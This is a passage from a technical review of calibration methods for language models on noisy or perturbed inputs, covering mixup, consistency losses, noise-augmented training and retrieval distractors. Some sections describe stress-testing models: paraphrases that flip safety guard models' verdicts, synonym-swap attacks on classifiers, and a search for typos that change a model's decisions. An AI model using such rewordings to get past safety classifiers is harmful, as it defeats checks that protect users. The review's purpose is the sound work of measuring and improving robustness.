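| Ordinary, then temperature scaling | 5.0 | 13.3 | 25.4 |
| Label smoothing | 4.7 | 13.8 | 27.4 |
| Entropy penalty | 4.5 | 15.5 | 29.6 |
| Mixup of embeddings | 5.6 | 12.8 | 25.7 |
| Mixup of hidden states | 6.5 | 10.4 | 22.7 |
| On- and off-manifold samples | 3.5 | 18.3 | 37.4 |

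The new method came first in 17 of the 18 comparisons, and its accuracy stayed within half a point of ordinary BERT's. Plain mixup did no better on average than the softer losses.

The detection scores need some caution. No threshold is above 50%, so a model can improve its score by lowering its confidence overall, without ranking its answers any better. Temperature scaling probably improved its score this way. Detection also depended heavily on how much the foreign texts differed from the training texts. For a model trained on newsgroup posts, the new method raised the score from 21.7 to 63.9 when the foreign texts were film reviews, but only from 2.7 to 9.7 when they were posts from other newsgroups.

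The off-manifold samples mattered most for detection. Without them, the detection score for film reviews fell from 63.9 to 43.9. The on-manifold samples accounted for most of the improvement in ECE, but it isn't clear that interpolation was the cause. Used alone at the default step size of 0.0001, they gave an ECE of 4.48% and 6.76% on the two newsgroup datasets, close to label smoothing's 4.35% and 6.15%. A step that small may leave the text almost unchanged, so the model may just be learning from the original text with a softened label. Steps ten or a hundred times larger gave a lower ECE than label smoothing on both datasets, which is better evidence that interpolation helps.

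### Pairing easy examples with hard ones

Park and Caragea (2022), in *On the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models using Mixup*, choose the partners instead of drawing them at random. They first train a model normally and record, after each pass $t$ through the data, the gap between the logit of the correct class and the largest other logit. The average of this gap over $T$ passes is the area under the margin:

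$$\text{AUM}(x,y)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(z_y^{(t)}-\max_{k\ne y}z_k^{(t)}\Bigr).$$

An example with gaps of −1, 2 and 5 has an area of 2. Examples with an area above the median count as easy, and the rest count as hard or ambiguous. For BERT on SNLI, the median was 3.5, so this example would be in the second group. Mixing examples from the two groups is meant to produce examples of intermediate difficulty and teach the model a matching level of confidence.

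Each example gets two partners from the opposite half, one with a similar saliency map and one with a dissimilar map. Saliency here means the size of the loss gradient for each logit, though the term often refers to the words that most affect an answer. For cross-entropy, that size equals $|s_k-y_k|$, the difference between the probability a class receives and its target. Suppose the correct answer to an easy SNLI example is entailment, and BERT gives 96% to entailment, 3% to neutral and 1% to contradiction. The example's map is (0.04, 0.03, 0.01). A hard example with the same correct answer and probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% has the map (0.40, 0.30, 0.10). The two maps point in the same direction, so their cosine similarity is 1. A hard example whose correct answer is contradiction, with probabilities of 5%, 30% and 65% in the same order, has a similarity of 0.61 to the easy example.

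Park and Caragea then blend the vectors that summarize each text and train on a loss that weights the original example 0.8 and each blend 0.1. They expect blends with similar partners, which resemble the training data, to improve calibration on that kind of data, and blends with dissimilar partners, which resemble unfamiliar data, to improve it on test data from elsewhere. The table gives ECE (%) on three test sets of the latter kind, which Desai and Durrett also used.

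| Training | BERT, MNLI | BERT, TwitterPPDB | BERT, HellaSWAG | RoBERTa, MNLI | RoBERTa, TwitterPPDB | RoBERTa, HellaSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.09 | 8.51 | 12.62 | 3.62 | 9.55 | 11.93 |
| Ordinary, then temperature scaling | 3.61 | 7.15 | 12.83 | 1.46 | 7.86 | 11.22 |
| Mixup of embeddings | 19.51 | 11.70 | 10.93 | 16.85 | 11.03 | 7.02 |
| The same, then temperature scaling | 3.56 | 5.03 | 4.24 | 5.65 | 5.41 | 3.90 |
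| Chosen partners | 2.73 | 5.69 | 5.49 | 1.41 | 3.94 | 2.40 |

Mixing with chosen partners gave better calibration than ordinary training with temperature scaling in all six columns, though only barely for RoBERTa on MNLI. This is the best evidence that mixing can improve a text model's calibration more than a temperature fitted on clean data. Plain mixup made calibration worse in four of the six columns, and on all three familiar test sets for both models. Kong and colleagues found that it improved calibration on familiar data, but their ordinary BERT began with an ECE of 7% to 12%, while Park and Caragea's was already below 3%. Kong and colleagues also tuned the mixing strength for the best ECE, while Park and Caragea used a fixed $\alpha$ of 0.4.

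The explanation for the two kinds of partner is less convincing. Removing either the similar or the dissimilar partner raised ECE on every unfamiliar test set, and each removal raised it more than the other in three of the six cases. The saliency map also can't work as described on a task with two classes, because the two differences $|s_k-y_k|$ are then always equal. Every pair of examples therefore has a similarity of 1, and the choice of partner is arbitrary. This applies to the model tested on TwitterPPDB, so choosing partners by saliency probably isn't what lowered ECE there.

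### Mixup after temperature scaling

Critics of mixup accept that it lowers confidence but doubt that this helps a developer who would apply temperature scaling anyway. *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared mixup with ordinary training on four image datasets, using four networks and three mixing strengths. Mixup had lower ECE in nearly 60% of cases before temperature scaling but higher ECE in nearly 82% after it, though the differences after scaling were at most about a percentage point.

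Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the soft labels. Mixup blends each example with a random partner, so on average it pulls every label towards the mean label, which amounts to label smoothing when the classes are balanced. Versions that blended images but kept hard labels were easier to correct with a temperature than versions with softened labels, but less accurate. This is compatible with the earlier finding that soft labels produce mixup's benefit, because that comparison didn't include temperature scaling. *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (2023) also found that mixup can be worse than ordinary training after temperature scaling. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) found the reverse on image datasets with noisy labels, where temperature scaling did not make ordinary training as good as mixup.

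Mixup may be more likely to harm calibration in pre-trained models. In *On Calibration of Mixup Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Maroñas, Ramos and Paredes (2020) applied mixup to image networks already trained on ImageNet. Average ECE rose from 2.39% to 14.22% on photographs of birds and from 2.06% to 18.13% on cars, though accuracy on the cars hardly changed. They point out that mixup assumes confidence should change linearly between examples, whether or not the real classes overlap in that way. Most language models are also pre-trained, and Park and Caragea saw a similar but smaller increase in ECE.

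Mixup can also harm calibration when combined with other methods. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) found that image models became underconfident when they used both mixup and an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several networks. Applying mixup only to classes on which the model was overconfident corrected the underconfidence.

### A blend is not a misspelt sentence

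The case for using mixup on perturbed text is an inference from these results, and there are two reasons to doubt it. First, a typo doesn't move a sentence towards another training example. "Whihc river flows through Paris?" contains fragments that rarely appear in that position in the training data, and it may be nowhere near a line between two correctly spelt questions. Second, a 70/30 blend contains part of another example, so it makes sense to give that example's label 30% of the weight, but a misspelt question still has only one right answer. How far confidence should fall depends on how often the model now gets the question wrong, which mixup doesn't measure.

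Mixup's rule would set the wrong target for an input with a distractor, even though the added material makes the input look more like a blend. If a passage about London appears before a question about which river runs through Paris, the rule would assign some probability to the Thames, although the Seine is still the only correct answer.

The unfamiliar texts in these studies don't show whether mixing training examples improves calibration on perturbed inputs. MNLI, TwitterPPDB and HellaSWAG are separate datasets, not perturbed text. Many of the unfamiliar texts that Kong and colleagues used belong to none of the model's classes, so every answer is wrong and the model should have the lowest possible confidence. Thulasidasan and colleagues left adversarially perturbed inputs to future work. None of the mixup studies discussed here measured a text model's calibration under typos or paraphrases,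 though others may have.

Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) came closest to testing this view in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*. They attacked mixup-trained text classifiers by swapping words for synonyms, but reported only accuracy. They also tried adding attacked texts to the training data, with and without mixup. The ranges below cover two ways of blending hidden states.

| Accuracy under attack (%) | Ordinary | Mixup | Attacked texts | Both |
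|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2, PWWS | 14.8 | 21.2–22.5 | 27.2 | 31.5–38.8 |
| BERT, IMDB, TextFooler | 1.6 | 0.0–2.7 | 3.1 | 4.5–17.4 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB, TextFooler | 6.4 | 21.1–22.3 | 12.5 | 49.2–51.8 |
| RoBERTa, AG News, PWWS | 47.5 | 45.1–45.7 | 67.0 | 69.7–70.0 |

Mixup alone helped unevenly and made no improvement on AG News, a set of news articles. The combination did better in every row, perhaps because it includes blends of clean and attacked texts, which lie in the direction of an attack. Si and colleagues generated new attacks against each model. This was necessary because, on a fixed set of attacked SST-2 sentences, retraining ordinary BERT with a different random seed raised accuracy from 19% to 45%.

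As with FreeLB and SMART, accuracy alone doesn't show whether confidence rose too, although mixup's soft labels make that less likely.

### Mixup in larger generative models

Researchers have begun to use mixup on generative models, mostly to improve their answers. In *SFTMix*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to follow instructions. They first tuned a reference model and split the training data by the probability it assigned to each response. They then blended the last hidden states of probable and improbable responses, position by position, and added the loss on these blends to the usual loss with a weight of 0.2. Average accuracy on four medical tests rose from 60.7% to 62.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 54.3% to 56.0% for Mistral-7B.

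SFTMix also reduced the spread of confidence across training examples by 7%. "Confidence" here means how predictable a whole response is, not the probability that it is correct, so this result is not evidence of better calibration.

Two papers from 2025 do measure calibration, but both blend images. *CalibrateMix* pairs easy examples with hard ones, as Park and Caragea did, to train image classifiers partly on unlabelled pictures, and reports lower ECE than existing methods. *MergeMix* uses a related method on models that answer questions about images, and reports that blending can lower ECE on short answers when training also includes a loss that ranks responses. Neither result shows how a model's confidence changes when a question is reworded or misspelt.

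## The view that clean and corrupted inputs should get the same output

Unlike mixup, consistency training uses corrupted inputs directly. The model processes a clean input and a corrupted copy of it, and a consistency loss penalizes any difference between the two outputs. SMART applies this loss to tiny changes in embeddings, but most versions use visible edits, such as typos and paraphrases for text or rotations for images. Proponents argue that an edit that doesn't change the correct answer shouldn't change the model's output. A model that is calibrated on clean inputs would then stay calibrated on corrupted ones.

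### Measuring the difference between two outputs

Let $P$ and $Q$ be the model's probabilities for the clean and the corrupted input. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_k P_k\ln\frac{P_k}{Q_k}.$$

It depends on which output comes first, and it has no upper limit. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence compares each output with their average $M$ instead:

$$\text{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q).$$

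Englesson and Azizpour (2021) point out in *Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* that JS divergence is the same in both directions, has an upper limit, and is zero only when the outputs are equal. For two outputs, the limit is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

Suppose a model with two classes gives probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) on a clean sentence and (0.6, 0.4) on a misspelt copy. The average is (0.75, 0.25). The KL divergence from the average is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.75) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.25) = 0.072 for the clean output and 0.6 ln(0.6/0.75) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.25) = 0.054 for the misspelt one. The JS divergence is the mean of these two values, about 0.063 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

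If the model gives (0.9, 0.1) on both versions, every logarithm is $\ln 1$, so the divergence is zero even if the second class is correct. Like SMART's penalty, the consistency loss doesn't penalize a wrong answer given with the same confidence on both versions.

### What matching outputs does to calibration

If every corrupted input got exactly the same output as its clean original, the model's answers, confidence and accuracy would be the same on both sets. Its calibration on corrupted text would therefore be no better or worse than on clean text.

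The earlier typo example shows why this could work. Average confidence hardly moved, but accuracy fell by 20 points, so at least 20 answers in every 100 changed from right to wrong. With two options, the JS divergence is 0.35 when the output changes from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.12, 0.88), but only 0.0005 when it changes to (0.88, 0.12). The consistency loss therefore acts almost entirely on the questions that the typos made the model get wrong, whereas label smoothing applies equally to every question.

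A model can't always give clean and corrupted inputs the same output, because an edit can destroy information. Suppose typing errors turn both "now" and "not" into "noe", so that "The shop is noe open" could have come from either sentence. If the model is certain that the shop is open when it reads one clean sentence and certain that it is closed when it reads the other, no single output for the misspelt sentence can match both. When the two originals are equally common, the output with the lowest average KL divergence from the clean outputs is 50% for each answer. More generally, if the clean outputs stay fixed and come first in the KL formula, the best output is their average. This loss can therefore teach a model to lower its confidence when an input changes, which critics say is sometimes necessary, provided that the training edits include ambiguous cases like this one.

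*Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) makes the broader claim that smoother internal representations improve calibration by making confidence change gradually as the input changes. Gradual change alone doesn't guarantee good calibration, because confidence can still be far from accuracy.

### Avoiding a constant output

A model could reduce its consistency loss to zero by ignoring the input and always giving the same output. The usual safeguard is to keep the ordinary loss on labelled clean examples. With $p$ the probability of the correct class on the clean input $x$, $\tilde{x}$ its corrupted copy, $D$ a divergence and $\lambda$ a weight, the total loss is

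$$L=-\ln p+\lambda\,D\bigl(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(\tilde{x})\bigr).$$

For two equally common classes, a constant output of 50% has a loss of 0.69 per example. The model in the first example above has a loss of 0.105 + 0.063$\lambda$ if its clean answer is right. The constant output has the lower loss only when the weight $\lambda$ is above about 9.

Many methods also stop the gradient on the clean side and treat the clean output as a fixed target. Without this step, training could close a gap between 90% confidence on the clean input and 60% on the corrupted one by lowering the 90% as well as raising the 60%. *AlphaMatch* (2020) suggests that stopping the gradient works better because information then passes from the clean input to the corrupted one and interferes less with the labelled loss. The clean output can still shift a little because both outputs come from the same parameters.

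Stopping the gradient matters most when there are no labels. *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (2020) trained an image network to give matching outputs for two altered versions of each picture. With the gradient stopped on one side, the network learned useful features. Without the stopped gradient, its outputs collapsed to a constant, and its accuracy on ImageNet was 0.1%, the level of chance. A constant output minimizes the consistency loss whether or not the gradient is stopped, so stopping it changes the path training takes but doesn't by itself rule out collapse. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) shows in a simplified system that stopping the gradient removes feedback between the two sides.

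### AugMix and its predecessors

Researchers adopted consistency losses partly to learn from unlabelled data, since comparing two outputs doesn't require knowing the correct answer. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (2019) set out a general framework for this, in which every altered example had to keep the original's label. Later that year, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues used a consistency loss in *AugMix* (2019) to make image classifiers more accurate and better calibrated on corrupted images.

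AugMix passes each image through three chains of one to three random operations, such as rotating it or reducing its number of colours. It blends the three results, then blends that image with the original. It does this twice to produce two altered images. The loss is the ordinary loss on the original plus the JS divergence among the model's outputs for the original and the two altered images. Hendrycks and colleagues left out operations that overlapped with the 15 kinds of test corruption, so noise, blur and simulated weather appeared only at test time.

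The table gives percentages averaged over four networks on CIFAR-10. Its calibration error is a root mean square, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does, so the figures aren't comparable with ECEs elsewhere.

| Training | Wrong answers, corrupted | Calibration error, clean | Calibration error, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.0 | 5.7 | 23.0 |
| Mixup | 23.5 | 13.9 | 11.4 |
| Adversarial | 27.2 | 11.0 | 11.9 |
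| AugMix | 12.5 | 3.6 | 8.5 |

AugMix had the lowest calibration error on both clean and corrupted images. Mixup and adversarial training improved calibration on corrupted images but worsened it on clean ones. Higher accuracy could account for all of AugMix's improvement on corrupted images, because the error rate fell by 16.5 points and calibration error by 14.5. Proponents would expect this if the loss corrects answers.

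But most of the gain in accuracy came from the altered images, not the consistency loss. For one of the networks, the images alone lowered the error rate on corrupted CIFAR-10 from 26.9% to 13.1%, and adding the JS term lowered it to 11.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues didn't report calibration without the JS term, so its share of the improvement in calibration is unknown. Englesson and Azizpour isolated such a term in *Consistency Regularization Can Improve Robustness to Label Noise* (2021), and it raised accuracy from 68.7% to 74.3% when 40% of the CIFAR-100 training labels were wrong. They measured accuracy rather than calibration, though, and wrong labels are a different problem from corrupted test inputs.

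On ImageNet, calibration error with ensembles and AugMix stayed nearly steady as the corruptions became more severe, even though the models made more errors. Their confidence must have fallen roughly in step with their accuracy, so training for consistent outputs doesn't necessarily keep confidence at the level it has on clean inputs.

### Guard models trained on paraphrases

The main evidence from language models comes from *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025), which studies guard models. These models estimate the probability that another model's reply is safe, and their scores can depend heavily on wording. In one case, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" scored 0.98, while "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" scored 0.41, which counts as unsafe.

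Pinneri and Louizos tested two sizes each of the guard models LLaMA Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Qwen 1.5 4B wrote replies to prompts from ToxiGen, a hate-speech dataset, then paraphrased the replies and discarded paraphrases that it judged to have a different meaning. The label-flip rate is the share of original replies for which at least one paraphrase changed the guard model's verdict. Before training, the rate was below 1% for replies scored as confidently safe, but 36–75% for those scored as confidently unsafe. The unsafe groups were probably small, since several of their rates are simple fractions such as 50%, 60% and 75%.

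Their training uses no labels. For each set of $n$ paraphrases with scores $p_i$, it picks a shared target $\hat{p}$ and minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|p_i-\hat{p}|.$$

This is an absolute difference rather than a KL or JS divergence, but it is also zero when all the scores agree. The choice of target matters a great deal because there is no labelled loss. When the target was the mean score, the models partially collapsed to a constant output, drifting towards calling everything safe. Some no longer rated any reply as confidently unsafe, and average accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of replies with human safety labels, fell by 0.7 points for the larger models and 1.3 for the smaller ones. A guard model that calls everything safe never changes its verdict, so its flip rate is zero.

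Pinneri and Louizos therefore made the target depend on how the scores are spread. The target is the 25th percentile if a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest, the 75th if a few score much lower, and the 40th otherwise. For scores of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.90, the mean is 0.41, but the new target is about 0.24, close to the three similar scores.

All results in the table are percentages. The flip rates are averages over replies that the model originally scored as unsafe, ambiguous and safe, and ECE is measured on BeaverTails. The last two columns add temperature scaling.

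| Guard model | Flip rate, before | Flip rate, after | ECE, before | ECE, after | ECE, before, scaled | ECE, after, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 50.9 | 18.2 | 28.7 | 18.6 | 18.1 | 12.0 |
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 44.5 | 24.7 | 25.6 | 18.2 | 17.4 | 11.8 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 28.4 | 15.2 | 4.7 | 9.0 | 5.6 | 7.3 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 27.9 | 9.1 | 8.7 | 13.0 | 8.7 | 4.5 |
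| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0 | 6.5 | 48.4 | 42.8 | 32.2 | 22.0 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8 | 15.7 | 48.4 | 44.4 | 38.5 | 23.7 |

Flip rates fell for every model, by 58% on average. Accuracy on BeaverTails rose by 1 to 3 points for five of the six models, even though the training used no labels. A plausible reason is that the other paraphrases in a set can correct a wrong score for one wording. The benefit extended partly to styles absent from training, such as legalese and pirate talk. In those styles, flips became rarer for all six models on replies confidently rated unsafe, but more common for three models on replies confidently rated safe.

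The paraphrases are a weak point. Pinneri and Louizos tested Qwen's judgement on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, and only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close enough in meaning. A stricter cutoff raised this to 83%. Their examples include "Don't let anyone in" and "Prevent any unauthorized access", which are different instructions. Some of the flips may therefore have been justified, in which case training would have taught the models to ignore real differences.

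### Why the guard models' calibration changed

Pinneri and Louizos report that training reduced ECE by up to 40% even though calibration was not an objective. But in their figures, the largest drop is about 35%, for LLaMA Guard 1B, and ECE rose for both Granite Guardian models. They measured ECE only on BeaverTails replies in their original wording, so the study doesn't show whether training improved the guard models' calibration on paraphrases.

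Their explanation is that a model trained to ignore changes in wording develops more stable internal representations, which lead to more reliable probabilities. Granite Guardian doesn't fit this explanation, because its calibration got worse even though its flip rates fell by 46% and 67%, about as much as the other models'.

A simpler explanation is that the training made the models less confident. The best temperature for LLaMA Guard fell from 5 to about 3, so the trained models needed less correction for overconfidence. For Granite Guardian it fell from 1.13 to 0.75 at the smaller size and from 0.96 to 0.57 at the larger, so both trained models were underconfident. Lower confidence would have helped LLaMA Guard, which was overconfident, and harmed Granite Guardian, which was already fairly well calibrated. A target inside the range of scores could lower confidence by pulling extreme scores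 towards the middle. The softer losses also help overconfident models and harm well-calibrated ones.

Temperature scaling alone gave a lower ECE than consistency training alone for all six models. Combining them gave a lower ECE than temperature scaling alone for five of the six, which suggests that the training also helps. But the fitted temperature reached its upper limit of 5 for the original LLaMA Guard and ShieldGemma models, so a higher limit might have reduced the difference between temperature scaling alone and the combination. The limit didn't affect the Granite Guardian models, and for those the combination lowered ECE for the larger model but raised it for the smaller one.

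Pinneri and Louizos also claim that the reverse is true, because temperature scaling reduced the flip rate among ShieldGemma's ambiguous replies from 50% to 3%. But they also show that a temperature never changes a verdict, so it can't add or remove flips. It only moves replies between the safe, ambiguous and unsafe groups, which changes the flip rate within each group.

### When the extra loss adds nothing

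A consistency loss can't help much if the rest of the training already makes outputs agree. Basu (2026), in *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It*, found no benefit from adding one to SetFit, a method that trains a small text classifier from a few examples per class. SetFit first trains a 22-million-parameter sentence model to place texts from the same class close together and texts from different classes far apart. A simple classifier then uses those positions. Consistent answers were Basu's main goal, because the classifier had to recognize the intent behind requests to an AI assistant so that software could reuse a stored plan whenever someone asked for the same thing in different words.

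Basu made three variants of each training example by swapping, deleting or repeating words, and penalized the model for making different predictions for an example and its variant. The table gives averages over five training runs on MASSIVE, a set of voice-assistant commands, and NyayaBench, his own collection of requests.

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy (%) | Consistency (%) | Training time (s) |
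|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASSIVE | SetFit | 91.56 | 89.4 | 4.5 |
| MASSIVE | With consistency loss | 90.92 | 89.0 | 15.5 |
| NyayaBench | SetFit | 21.6 | 66.5 | 10.0 |
| NyayaBench | With consistency loss | 21.7 | 58.8 | 39.0 |

The loss lowered consistency on both datasets. On MASSIVE, accuracy varied by about 1.5 points between runs, so the differences are within the noise and show neither a benefit nor clear harm. The drop on NyayaBench is larger but harder to trust, because Basu reports 55.3% accuracy for SetFit on that dataset in the main experiments, more than twice the figure here. Something may have gone wrong in this comparison.

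Basu's explanation is that SetFit already places paraphrases close together, so the consistency loss adds little. The edits may also have done harm, because requests to an assistant are often only a few words long. Deleting "send" from "send email to Alice" removes the word that distinguishes it from "check email from Alice". Training the model to give the original and edited requests the same output would then make it worse at telling these two commands apart.

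The choice of edits may matter for images too. *TeachAugment* (2022) tried two consistency losses, one based on KL divergence and one on squared error, with flipped, cropped and partly masked images. Neither lowered the error rate below the baseline's. Edits that barely change the output produce almost no loss, and so almost no learning signal.

Basu didn't measure ECE for models trained with the consistency loss, but his figures for ordinary SetFit suggest that the loss would have been the wrong way to fix its calibration. SetFit had an ECE of 51.5% on MASSIVE, which Basu attributes to overconfidence. It must have been severely underconfident instead, because a model that gets about 92% of answers right can be overconfident by at most 8 points on average, and only 3.4% of SetFit's answers had a confidence of 60% or more. The consistency loss is already zero when two outputs are equally underconfident.

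## The view that models should train on noisy inputs

A consistency loss doesn't help if a model's output on clean text is wrong or badly calibrated. A simpler method is to add corrupted inputs to the training data with their correct answers and keep the ordinary loss. Proponents argue that a model can't learn how reliable its answers to misspelt questions are if it has only seen well-spelt ones. Researchers have tried this method with typos, and with misleading passages for models that answer from retrieved documents. The typo experiments compared accuracy, while the main study of misleading passages measured calibration in language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

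### What correct labels add

Suppose training replaces an input $x$ with a noisy copy $\tilde{x}$ in a share $\rho$ of cases and keeps the answer $y$. The average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[-(1-\rho)\ln p_\theta(y\mid x)-\rho\ln p_\theta(y\mid\tilde{x})\bigr].$$

For any given text, this loss is lowest when the probability the model gives each answer equals the share of training examples of that text with that answer. If "noe" replaced "now" in 70% of the training copies of the earlier sentence "The shop is noe open" and "not" in the rest, the best probability for "the shop is open" is 70%. Training on noisy text can therefore teach a model to answer correctly when a typo leaves the meaning clear and to express less confidence when it doesn't.

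Training on noisy inputs works only if the noise resembles what the model will see in use. French *sur* ("on") and *sûr* ("sure") differ by an accent. Suppose the two words are equally common, the rest of the sentence gives no clue, and training removes the accent from half the instances of *sûr*. A third of the training instances of *sur* then mean "sure", so the model should learn to read *sur* as "on" with 67% confidence. If users drop the accent only one time in ten, that reading is right 91% of the time, and the model is 24 points underconfident.

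A large model can also memorize its noisy training examples, in which case the noise teaches it little about doubt.

### Making typos

Most developers generate typos with a program that replaces a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, deletes it, doubles it or swaps it with the next one. Others collect real misspellings from edit histories, such as Wikipedia's, where a later correction shows what the writer meant. A program can generate unlimited typos, but they may be unlike the mistakes people make, and they did far more damage than real misspellings in the earlier test on school mathematics problems.

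The noise level is usually set as the share of words with a typo, often between 5% and 20%. Its effect depends on the length of the text. If each word has a 10% chance of a typo, a seven-word command has a 52% chance of containing at least one, while a 100-word review almost certainly contains several.

### Thresholds that fail on noisy text

Brom tested how such typos affect Jev and Laya, two decision models of the kind Delaunay audited. Jev is available only through an online service. Laya is an open model whose multilingual version has 322 million parameters, and Brom tested it both as released and after fine-tuning. The models chose among five possible purposes for each command in MASSIVE, the set of voice-assistant commands that Basu also used. The noise consisted of keyboard typos in 5%, 10% or 20% of words, swapped neighbouring words, missing accents, and lower-case text without punctuation.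 A "mixed" version combined all of these.

Brom's software accepts an answer if its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise sends the command to a person. The threshold comes with a promise that at least 95% of accepted answers are right. If $c$ of $n$ accepted answers in a clean sample are right, the uncertainty about the true accuracy $\theta$ is described by

$$\theta\sim\text{Beta}(c+1,\;n-c+1),$$

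and the rule picks the lowest threshold for which $\theta$ is at least 95% with a probability of 95%. Even a perfect record isn't enough below 58 accepted answers. Brom set thresholds on 1,000 samples of clean commands and checked each one on separate test commands. The table gives percentages, with typos in 10% of words in the mixed noise. A broken promise means that fewer than 95% of the accepted test answers were right.

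| Model and language | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, mixed noise | Promises broken, clean | Promises broken, mixed noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, Portuguese | 95.0 | 93.9 | 0 | 15 |
| Laya as released, Portuguese | 73.2 | 64.6 | 18 | 98 |
| Laya fine-tuned, Portuguese | 97.3 | 93.9 | 0 | 100 |
| Jev, English | 96.1 | 94.8 | 0 | 75 |
| Laya as released, English | 81.6 | 74.4 | 1 | 18 |
| Laya fine-tuned, English | 97.3 | 93.9 | 0 | 97 |

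Across both languages, 12 tests used typos or mixed noise. The guarantee failed for the fine-tuned Laya in 11 of them, at rates of 95% to 100%, and for Jev in nine, at rates of 13% to 81%.

Lost accuracy, rather than bad calibration, can explain most of these failures. On noisy Portuguese text, Jev and the fine-tuned Laya were equally accurate, yet Jev missed its target in 15% of cases and Laya in 100%. The fine-tuned Laya was so accurate on clean text that its threshold could accept about 999 commands in 1,000 and still meet the target. Once overall accuracy fell to 93.9%, a threshold that accepted nearly everything could not meet it. This would have happened even if confidence had fallen exactly as much as accuracy, because the threshold was too low to reject the doubtful answers. Jev was less accurate on clean text, so its threshold rejected about 25 commands in 1,000 and was often high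 enough to meet the target on noisy text.

The released Laya in English gives the most encouraging result for confidence itself. It lost more than seven points of accuracy, but 82% of its thresholds still held. Because the model was so weak, its thresholds had to be strict to reach 95%, and the answers that passed them must have remained mostly correct.

Brom also searched for the most damaging typos in 200 commands per language. In Portuguese, a single typo changed the fine-tuned Laya's decision on 27.5% of commands, and three typos changed it on 77.5%. Before the attack, the median confidence in the decisions that later changed was 99.99%, so high confidence on a clean command does not guarantee that the answer will stay the same after a typo. That confidence may still be well calibrated for the clean command, but calibration on the misspelt one depends on the model's confidence after the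 typo. In Brom's three worked examples, all of which ended in a wrong decision, the confidence after the typo was 92%, 90% and 33%.

### Training with half the items noised

Brom then fine-tuned Laya with the same recipe, but added a randomly chosen kind of noise to half of the training commands. Averaged over three training runs, accuracy under mixed noise with typos in 10% of words rose by 1.6 points in Portuguese (95% interval 0.7 to 2.4) and 0.8 points in English (95% interval 0.1 to 1.5), with no detectable loss on clean text. Brom describes the analysis as exploratory, although the test condition was fixed in advance.

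In Portuguese, training with noise raised accuracy on noisy text from 93.0% to 94.6%, recovering about half of the drop from 96.4% on clean text. This may not have been enough to keep the promised 95% accuracy, since a threshold that accepts almost every command would still give slightly less than that.

Brom compared the two recipes on accuracy, so it is unclear whether calibration also improved, as with FreeLB and SMART. The loss penalizes confident mistakes on noisy training commands, which should help, but only if the model hasn't memorized those commands. Measuring ECE on noisy commands under both recipes would show whether calibration improved, and it requires no new data.

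Brom also recommends including noise in the sample used to set the threshold, which would help with or without noisy training. A threshold set on commands like those in use reflects the model's lower accuracy on them, so it rejects more commands, which then go to a person. Training with noise could reduce that extra work.

### Noisy inputs and wrong answers

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) found that noise in the input did little harm compared with noise in the answers. The study fine-tuned GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B on review sentiment, questions about a passage, and translation. It corrupted 20%, 30% or 40% of the training examples by adding typos to about 10% of the input words, adding grammatical errors, or replacing the correct answer with a wrong one. The table shows sentiment accuracy as a percentage.

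| Training data | GPT-2 | Qwen2-0.5B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.3 | 94.4 | 94.1 |
| Typos in 40% of examples | 90.9 | 94.2 | 94.1 |
| Wrong labels in 40% of examples | 75.5 | 57.7 | 85.1 |

Typos sometimes helped. On questions about a passage, they raised Qwen2's score from 68.0 to about 70 at all three typo levels. These gains may not be reliable, because some of the scores are erratic. GPT-2 scored 35.3 and 34.9 on the same task with typos in 20% and 30% of examples, then 44.0 with typos in 40%. Llama-2 did much better with 40% wrong answers than with 30%.

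The scores measure answer quality, not calibration, but wrong labels also harm calibration. If 40% of the labels in a two-class task are wrong at random, the loss is lowest when the model gives the correct class only 60% probability. An edit that changes the meaning of an input, such as deleting "send" from "send email to Alice", has the same effect as a wrong label. A few letter errors in a long review seldom change its meaning.

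### When the noise is a misleading passage

Distractors add material around a question without changing the question itself, unlike typos, which make it harder to read. They are a common problem in retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's prompt. Those passages are often useless or wrong.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, sort retrieved passages into four types. The examples below use the earlier question about which river flows through the centre of Paris.

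| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Gold: supports the correct answer | An article that names the Seine as the river in Paris |
| Counterfactual: supports a wrong answer | An article that puts Paris on the Loire |
| Relevant: on the topic, but can't answer the question | A history of Paris that doesn't name the river |
| Irrelevant: about something else | A recipe for sourdough bread |

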